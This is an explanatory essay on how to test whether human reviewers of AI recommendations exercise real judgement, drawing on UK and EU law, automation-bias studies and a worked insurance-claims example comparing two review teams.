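The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers it engaged with thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that the tools were making some of them. In one case study, a manager sees each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. The manager concentrates on green candidates and only glances at red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager makes the final click.

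An average can hide this pattern. Suppose a manager opens the answers of 57 out of 60 candidates rated green, 45 out of 90 rated amber and 3 out of 150 rated red. She has opened 35% of the answers overall but only 2% of those from candidates rated red, who are the most likely to complain. The evaluator should therefore report results separately for favourable and unfavourable recommendations.

### Rubber stamps and the duty to inquire

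English public law has its own rules for officials, which apply whether or not data protection law does. If Parliament gives an official discretion, the official has to exercise it. In the lecture *AI and Public Law*, Sales (2025), a Supreme Court judge, cites a case in which a Home Secretary unlawfully acted as a "rubber stamp" for other people's advice. Sales suggests that an official could lawfully use AI if she can show that her oversight was meaningful, that she had the authority and competence to change the decision, and that she considered all the relevant data.

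Sales also thinks courts should examine whether the official considered the system's accuracy in live use and the importance of the factors it leaves out. A forecasting test can show whether the official knows where the system is inaccurate, and a perturbation test on a fact the system doesn't use can show whether the official considers those factors.

Courts are reluctant to accept new reasons that officials give after someone challenges a decision. Reasons recorded at the time therefore carry more legal weight, but a referee may have copied them from the AI's draft. Perturbation results can help show whether her decisions usually depend on those reasons.

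Under *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside*, a 1976 House of Lords case, decision-makers have a separate duty to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information they need to answer it. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* applies this to councils that use AI and warns that a council may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain where key inputs came from or how good they are.

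Three barristers considered the duty of inquiry in *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), commissioned by the campaign group Open Rights Group. The Home Office uses one AI tool to summarise asylum interviews and another to summarise information about applicants' countries. Cloisters' *Legal opinion finds Home Office use of AI in asylum decision-making* reports that the barristers concluded aspects of this use are likely to be unlawful. The opinion does not bind a court.

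Under *Tameside*, an official who relies on an AI summary to learn what an applicant said arguably needs good grounds to think the summary is complete. If she knows that one summary in 20 omits something important, and she could quickly check the transcript, relying on the summary alone looks like a failure to inquire.

English courts, however, usually let officials decide how much inquiry is necessary, and intervene only if no reasonable official could have thought the inquiry was enough. Good evidence that the summaries are accurate might therefore justify not reading the transcript. The most useful evidence is the tool's error rate on similar cases, what the official knew about that rate, how long a check takes and which checks she made. Measures of independence matter less here, because an official could make thorough inquiries and still follow the AI every time.

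### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for essential benefits. Article 14, which covers human oversight, was due to apply to these systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed this to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

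These rules mostly concern what a person is able to do, while Article 22 of the GDPR depends on what actually happened. A well-trained referee with plenty of time and full authority could still sign every draft without reading it. Her agency might meet much of what Article 14 requires, but her rulings could count as solely automated under Article 22. Control audits and tests of boundary recognition are therefore most relevant to Article 14, and perturbation tests and case records to Article 22.

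In Skitka's follow-up experiment, teaching people about automation bias only partly protected them from it, so training attendance is weak evidence of effective oversight. An evaluator should measure how often people accept wrong advice after training.

People may also have good reasons not to use their authority. In *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) argues that the Act requires a person who can override the system, but that the systems penalise that person. A control audit can reveal such penalties.

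### Why override rates are weak evidence

Staff who override the AI show that they can change an outcome, but we can learn little about their judgement from how often they do so unless we also know how often the AI is wrong. An agency that has to prove meaningful involvement may still be tempted to count overrides, and Hennis suggests that a reviewer should depart from the system's proposals "often enough to prove the route is real".

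Suppose a tool drafts decisions on appeals and 98% of its drafts are right. A careful referee who catches half of the errors and never overrides a correct draft will override one draft in 100 on average. She has about a 37% chance of overriding none in 100 appeals, the same record as a careless referee who signs every draft unread. If careful and careless referees are equally common, that record raises the probability that a referee is careless only from 50% to 73%. If the tool were wrong 20% of the time, the same record would be strong evidence of carelessness, because a careful referee would override about ten drafts on average.

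A high override rate is also inconclusive. Referees may override drafts at random, out of general distrust of AI, or because they are prejudiced against some claimants. If the agency treats overrides as proof of judgement, referees may also override drafts to look independent. Suppose the agency expects ten overrides in every 100 appeals from the tool that is right 98% of the time. Even a referee who catches both errors must reverse eight correct drafts to reach ten, which lowers accuracy from 98% to 92%. Some claimants would wrongly lose benefits as a result.

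### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) questions whether laws should rely on human oversight at all. Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of a biased tool by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and that person takes the blame when something goes wrong.

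The evidence on automation bias and moral crumple zones supports much of this criticism, but the criticism applies most strongly to oversight that nobody has tested. If an agency finds that its referees correct only 20% of wrongful denials, it can no longer honestly present their signatures as a safeguard. It can then give the referees more time, improve the tool or stop using it. Green's own proposal also depends on evidence, since agencies would have to justify using an algorithm, show that the planned oversight works and get public approval before adopting the algorithm.

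But good test results can legitimise a bad system too. Suppose a tool selects claimants for fraud investigation and picks far too many from one neighbourhood. Even if referees reviewed each file carefully and corrected most of the errors, people from that neighbourhood would still face more investigations than everyone else. Measuring how well the referees review files doesn't show whether the agency should use the tool.

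*Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) makes a related criticism of treating oversight as involving only an AI system and one designated person. Professionals also develop their judgement by talking to colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect, and a confident AI may discourage them from asking for advice. An evaluator could count how often referees discuss difficult appeals with each other before and after they start using an AI tool. A test of one referee at a screen would miss any change in these discussions.

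An agency is less likely to use test results as cover if it decides and publishes beforehand what result would make it withdraw the tool. For example, it might commit to suspending the tool if referees correct fewer than half of the wrongful denials in a test. If it will not name any result that would change its plans, Green's criticism applies to its testing as well.

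## Reading the measures together

Suppose an insurer uses an AI tool that recommends approving or denying each claim, and two teams make the final decisions. Over a month, each team handles 1,000 claims, and the tool is right on 900 of them. An evaluator audits both teams and gets these results:

| Measure | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 900) | 850 | 850 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 100) | 50 | 50 |
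| Acceptance rate | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Decisions that changed in twins reversing the cited fact | 60% | 20% |
| Decisions that changed in twins reversing an uncited fact | 15% | 18% |
| Claims of a new type flagged | 70% | 10% |
| Time per claim | 12 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Overriding the tool | Staff decide freely | Staff need a supervisor's consent |

Both teams accepted 94% of right recommendations and 50% of wrong ones, so any measure that uses only the advice, the final decision and the right answer will give them the same score. Both seem to have some judgement, because accepting 90% of the advice at random would have produced only 82% accuracy. But neither team was more accurate than the tool, because each corrected 50 of the tool's errors and introduced 50 new ones.

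### What produced the two records

Team B's screen, unlike Team A's, shows an automatic warning when the tool has low confidence in its recommendation. The warning appeared on 100 of Team B's claims, and the tool was wrong on 55 of those. Team B overrode the tool on 90 of the claims with a warning and on only 10 of the other 900. To check that the warning caused the overrides, the evaluator added it to 40 closed claims that had originally appeared without it. Team B overrode the tool on 36 of them.

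Most of the ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones therefore came from the software. A short program that reversed the recommendation whenever the warning appeared would have corrected 55 errors and introduced 45, for an accuracy of 91%, slightly better than Team B's.

The twin cases support this explanation. For each team, the evaluator took the 100 claims on which the tool was least confident and built two twins of each, one reversing the cited fact and one reversing an uncited fact. In Team A, the rate of changed decisions was 45 percentage points higher when the cited fact was reversed (margin of error about 12 points). In Team B, the rates were 20% for the cited fact and 18% for the uncited one, a difference of 2 points (margin about 11). People who override nine warnings in ten, whatever the file contains, would decide the same claim differently about 18% of the time,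 so Team B's results are what we would expect if the facts made no difference.

Suppose 100 claims of the new type arrive, and the tool is wrong on 60 of them but confident, so the warning seldom appears. Senior staff correctly decide every claim that a team flags, and the rest are decided as the tool recommends. Team A flags 70 claims, which leaves about 18 wrong decisions, while Team B flags 10, which leaves about 54. Both teams flag 5% of ordinary claims, so Team A is not simply more suspicious of all claims.

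### What each signature is worth

Team A's signature is good evidence that somebody read the claim and that the stated reason usually mattered. A customer who can disprove that reason has a fair chance of changing the decision. The signature also offers some protection on claims the tool can't handle. It doesn't make decisions on familiar claims more accurate, and Team A spends 200 hours on work that takes Team B 11.

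Team B's signature adds almost nothing beyond the tool and its warning. A customer who disproves the stated reason will probably get the same answer, and a court or regulator could reasonably treat the decisions as automated. The insurer would be using staff as a moral crumple zone if it held them responsible for the errors.

None of this shows that Team B's staff are less capable. Nobody can read a claim properly in 40 seconds, and having to ask for consent discourages staff from overriding the tool when they have no warning to point to. For a trial period, the evaluator could hide the warning, give Team B 12 minutes per claim, and let its staff override the tool without asking. If Team B's results then resemble Team A's, the insurer needs to change the job. If they don't, the staff may also need training.

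The insurer might decide that 189 extra hours per 1,000 claims is too many. It could then automate familiar claims openly, where the law allows, and give customers a real way to challenge the results. That would be more honest than asking people to sign off on claims they have no time to read.

### From patterns to repairs

Combining the measures helps an evaluator work out what to fix. The table lists common patterns and the most likely explanation for each. The evaluator should test an explanation before acting on it.

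| Pattern | What it suggests | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Staff accept right and wrong advice equally often | They can't tell good advice from bad | Give them evidence they can check the advice against |
| Reliance is well calibrated, but stated reasons have little effect | Staff follow a cue, such as a warning | Test the cue, then give staff time to read the file |
| Uncited facts affect decisions more than cited ones | Staff have a skill they can't describe, or a prejudice | Find out whether those facts are relevant |
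| Staff handle familiar cases well but flag few new ones | They know the tool's past errors but not its limits | Tell staff about updates and pool their error reports |
| The flip rate is high on open questions | The AI settles choices that belong to staff | Show the alternatives, and the case for each |
| Staff fix errors that the evaluator points out but find few themselves | They have authority but lack attention or knowledge | Reduce the caseload, or train staff on real errors |
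| Staff can't fix even the errors that the evaluator points out | They lack time, access or authority | Change the job before retraining anyone |

When a team shows several patterns, the order in which it fixes them matters. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents to argue that people can intervene effectively only if they understand the system, can see what it is doing and can control it. A pause button is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Giving Team B the right to override would also achieve little if its staff still had only 40 seconds per claim. Passi and Singh recommend assigning oversight only with the time, training, authority and expertise it requires.

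### Why a single score hides the difference

Managers may want one number for each team. Suppose the insurer combines four results, each out of 100, and gives accuracy the most weight:

| Component | Weight | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 90 | 90 |
| Claims finished on time | 20% | 45 | 97 |
| Effect of the cited fact, minus that of an uncited one | 10% | 45 | 2 |
| New claims flagged | 10% | 70 | 10 |
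| Composite score | | 74.5 | 74.6 |

Team B scores slightly higher because its speed makes up for ignoring the facts. With equal weights, Team A would lead by 62.5 to 49.8. The ranking depends on the weight given to speed relative to reading the file, and people who see only the final score can't tell that someone chose that weight. A score of 74.6 also doesn't help a manager decide whether to hire more staff, retrain current staff or change the rules.

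Averaging these measurements would not make sense because they estimate different things, unlike readings from three thermometers in one room. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) makes a similar point about how executives govern decisions that AI has helped to shape. Hill's theory has four components, which it treats as distinct rather than as symptoms of a single trait: setting limits on the AI's use, challenging how it frames a problem, calibrating reliance on it, and approving decisions with the power to change them and a duty to explain them. Hill also recommends assessing the outcome and its justification separately. The theory has not yet been tested, but the distinction between outcome and justification applies well to the two teams, whose outcomes are equally good but whose justifications differ in quality.

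A questionnaire would be easy to add to such a score. Fischer and Schraffenberger argue in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?* that measures of outcomes don't capture how much thought people put into a decision. They propose asking people whether the system helped them compare options or evaluate information, but they have not yet validated the questions. Since people are often wrong about what influenced them, an evaluator should first use twin cases to check whether people with high questionnaire scores are also strongly influenced by the facts they cite.

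Averages can also hide whom the errors affect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which participants made pretrial decisions with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make them more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

If managers need a yes-or-no answer, they can set a separate minimum for each measure before they see the results, so that doing well on one measure can't make up for failing another. For example, they might require a cited fact to change decisions at least 30 percentage points more often than an uncited one, staff to flag at least half of new claims, and everyone to have the power to override. Team A would pass all three and Team B would fail all three.

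### What happens when overrides become a target

Suppose the insurer worries that its staff are too passive and tells each team to override 15% of recommendations instead of 10%. Each team then needs 50 more overrides. If staff pick them arbitrarily from the 900 recommendations they now accept, about 3 will correct an error and 47 will introduce one. Accuracy falls from 90% to about 85.6%, while staff appear more independent in the report to managers.

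Team B could meet the target without reading anything more. Its supplier would only have to show the warning on more claims.

A target can also go out of date. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites studies that link stronger over-reliance to harder decisions and more elaborate explanations, so the same people may override the AI too little if their cases get harder or its explanations get more elaborate.

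*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends reviewing decisions that agree with the AI as well as those that don't. If the insurer reviewed only overrides, it would find that half were mistakes and might tell staff to accept more recommendations. If it also sampled accepted recommendations, it would find that about one in 18 was wrong. Reviewers should see each claim without knowing what the tool recommended or what the team decided, so that they don't simply agree with either.

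### Making people think before they accept advice

A remedy can improve one measure and worsen another, so the evaluator should repeat all the measures after introducing it. But a rise in over-reliance isn't always a reason to reject a remedy. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people reviewing court judgments against defendants who had not responded to a lawsuit. The AI caused reviewers to make some errors, but following its correct advice improved their accuracy more than following its wrong advice reduced it.

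*Cognitive forcing* means designing a task so that people must stop and think before continuing. For example, asking for an initial judgement reduced over-reliance in the 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. But *Cybernetic and Epistemic* notes that participants preferred and trusted the designs that did not ask for one. An office that chose its software by staff satisfaction would therefore tend to remove this protection. The protection is also unreliable, since judging first did not help clinicians notice a failing AI in the heart-sound study.

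Cognitive forcing also takes time. If recording an initial judgement takes three minutes, reviewing 1,000 claims takes 50 hours longer. Team B's staff couldn't do it in 40 seconds and would probably enter a guess to reach the next screen.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer work. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising an article, each with a plan and a draft from an AI. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both exercises, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

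The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and the group that imagined a failed step accepted the most. The difference between them was statistically significant, and the reported effect size implies a gap of at most about 19 percentage points. But neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed", so the experiment does not show that either exercise works better than no exercise. The significance test also seems to have treated the 285 answers from these two groups as independent, although they came from only 95 people.

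A second analysis in the paper, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, ranked the four groups in exactly the reverse of the unadjusted order. In the adjusted analysis, the group that looked for assumptions had 0.45 times the odds of judging a draft correctly compared with the group that clicked "Proceed". It also found that people judged faulty drafts more accurately than sound ones, while the unadjusted figures showed the opposite. Everyone did all five tasks, so adjusting for individual differences should not reverse a comparison between tasks. One possible explanation is that the codes for right and wrong answers were swapped in the adjusted analysis. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the experiment is weak evidence for or against the remedy.

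The exercises did not significantly increase participants' reported effort. Participants rated the exercise about a failed step as more helpful, even though the people who did it accepted more faulty drafts than any other group. Satisfaction ratings would again have been a poor basis for choosing a design.

### What explanations change

Explanations can help people catch errors in one task but not in another, as the puzzle and logic experiments by Cohen and colleagues show.

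| Task | What people saw with the AI's answer | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | AI's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Logic questions | Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Logic questions | AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Logic questions | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Logic questions | Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% |

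On the logic questions, the AI's explanations improved both measures. People may have been able to check each step of a written argument against the question, which is harder with a description of a visual pattern. They still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

On the puzzles, people who saw explanations followed more of the AI's correct advice but corrected fewer of its errors than people who saw probabilities. With only 20 people in each group, these differences were not statistically significant. If they are real, the better choice depends on the AI's accuracy. At the experiment's 60%, showing probabilities leads to more right answers (60.5% against 57.0%). If people behaved the same way with a 90% accurate AI, showing explanations would lead to more (77.4% against 72.0%). The two would be equal at about 72% AI accuracy. An insurer that switched to explanations as its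 tool improved could therefore see accuracy rise while staff caught a smaller share of the tool's remaining errors.

Explanations may also reduce the benefit of expertise. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong answer without reasoning, tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time, significantly less often than the public (75.5%). When the AI also gave written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

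In the hiring experiment described earlier, reading the AI's reasoning also led people to give somewhat less weight to their own information. An insurer should therefore repeat its twin cases after adding explanations, even if accuracy has risen.

### Presenting the best case for each option

An AI can also give arguments without recommending anything. Fischer and Schraffenberger describe two such designs as promising but do not test them. One presents evidence for and against a decision, and the other gives doctors two explanations of an X-ray, one for a spinal fracture and one against. Herdağdelen and colleagues make a similar suggestion, but their trial did not test it because the agent argued for only one side.

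Removing the recommendation may help with open questions but lead to more errors on questions that have a right answer. Suppose Team A would get 80% of claims right without the tool. If equally persuasive arguments for both sides left its staff no better informed, they would make 200 errors in 1,000 claims, instead of 100 with the recommendation. An insurer could limit these errors by letting the tool recommend answers to factual questions, such as when a pipe burst, and present both sides of open ones, such as whether the customer took reasonable care.

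A second argument also adds reading time, about 33 hours over 1,000 claims if it takes two minutes to read. Staff in a hurry may read only the first argument, and the order would then influence them much as a recommendation does. To test for this, the evaluator can randomise the order and calculate a flip rate for the argument that comes first. The lengths and strengths of the arguments may have similar effects.

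An insurer could compare this flip rate with that of a tool that argues for one side. Measuring the difference to within 20 percentage points would take up to 384 independent decisions. That sample would be enough to detect a large fall, such as one from 72 points to 36, but it could miss a smaller improvement that still matters to customers.

### Whether people keep the skill to judge

An audit describes a team at one point in time, but people may lose skills as they use the AI. Hill's theory suggests how this could happen. An analyst might write, with moderate confidence, that an option is best if demand stays high and a supplier remains available. After an AI summarises the analysis and a manager shortens the summary, the executive may read only that the option is best. Hill calls this loss of important conditions and doubts *qualification attrition*. Everyone involved may have done a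 reasonable job, but the executive approves the option without knowing what the approval depends on.

If this happens repeatedly, people get little practice asking what a conclusion depends on. Hill suggests that they may become worse at evaluating the AI's work if they keep accepting polished output without checking its grounds against later evidence. Hill treats the long-term effects as an open research question, and notes that a survey linking confidence in AI with less critical thinking cannot show that AI caused a decline. Mitchell and colleagues are more confident that the harm is real, and also warn that people who learn a task with AI may never develop the skills they need to oversee the AI.

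A team's decisions can become more accurate even as the team gets worse at catching the tool's mistakes. Suppose Team A starts out catching 50% of wrong recommendations, and this share falls by a tenth every three months. After two years, the team catches 22%. Meanwhile, the tool's accuracy improves from 90% to 95%, and the team still overrides right recommendations at the same rate.

| | At the start | Two years later |
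|---|---|---|
| Tool's accuracy | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 50% | 22% |
| Team's accuracy | 90% | 90.8% |

Managers who tracked only the team's accuracy would see a slight improvement. They would miss both the loss of skill and the fact that the team now does worse than the tool.

To detect skill loss, the evaluator can plant 50 wrong recommendations among closed claims at the start and again two years later. A fall in the share caught from 50% to 22% would exceed the margin of error on the difference, which is about 18 points. Both tests should include the same people, because the team's average can also fall when experienced staff leave. The claims should be equally difficult each time, and some staff should keep working without the tool if possible, so that fatigue or a change in working conditions isn't mistaken for skill loss.

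Hill's theory also suggests an earlier sign of trouble. The evaluator can list the conditions and doubts in the original file, then check how many appear in the AI's summary and how many the person who signs can name. If the summaries stay equally complete but staff name fewer conditions each year, staff are paying less attention or losing skill. If the summaries become less complete, the insurer should fix the summaries before retraining staff.

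Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating staff and organising work so that staff keep their skills. Regular practice without the tool would help maintain those skills. But if Team A decided 50 of every 1,000 live claims unaided and got 80% of them right, it would make about five more errors than with the tool. Practising on closed claims would avoid those errors but take ten hours. The insurer would still have to check whether staff who get the practice catch more wrong recommendations than those who don't.
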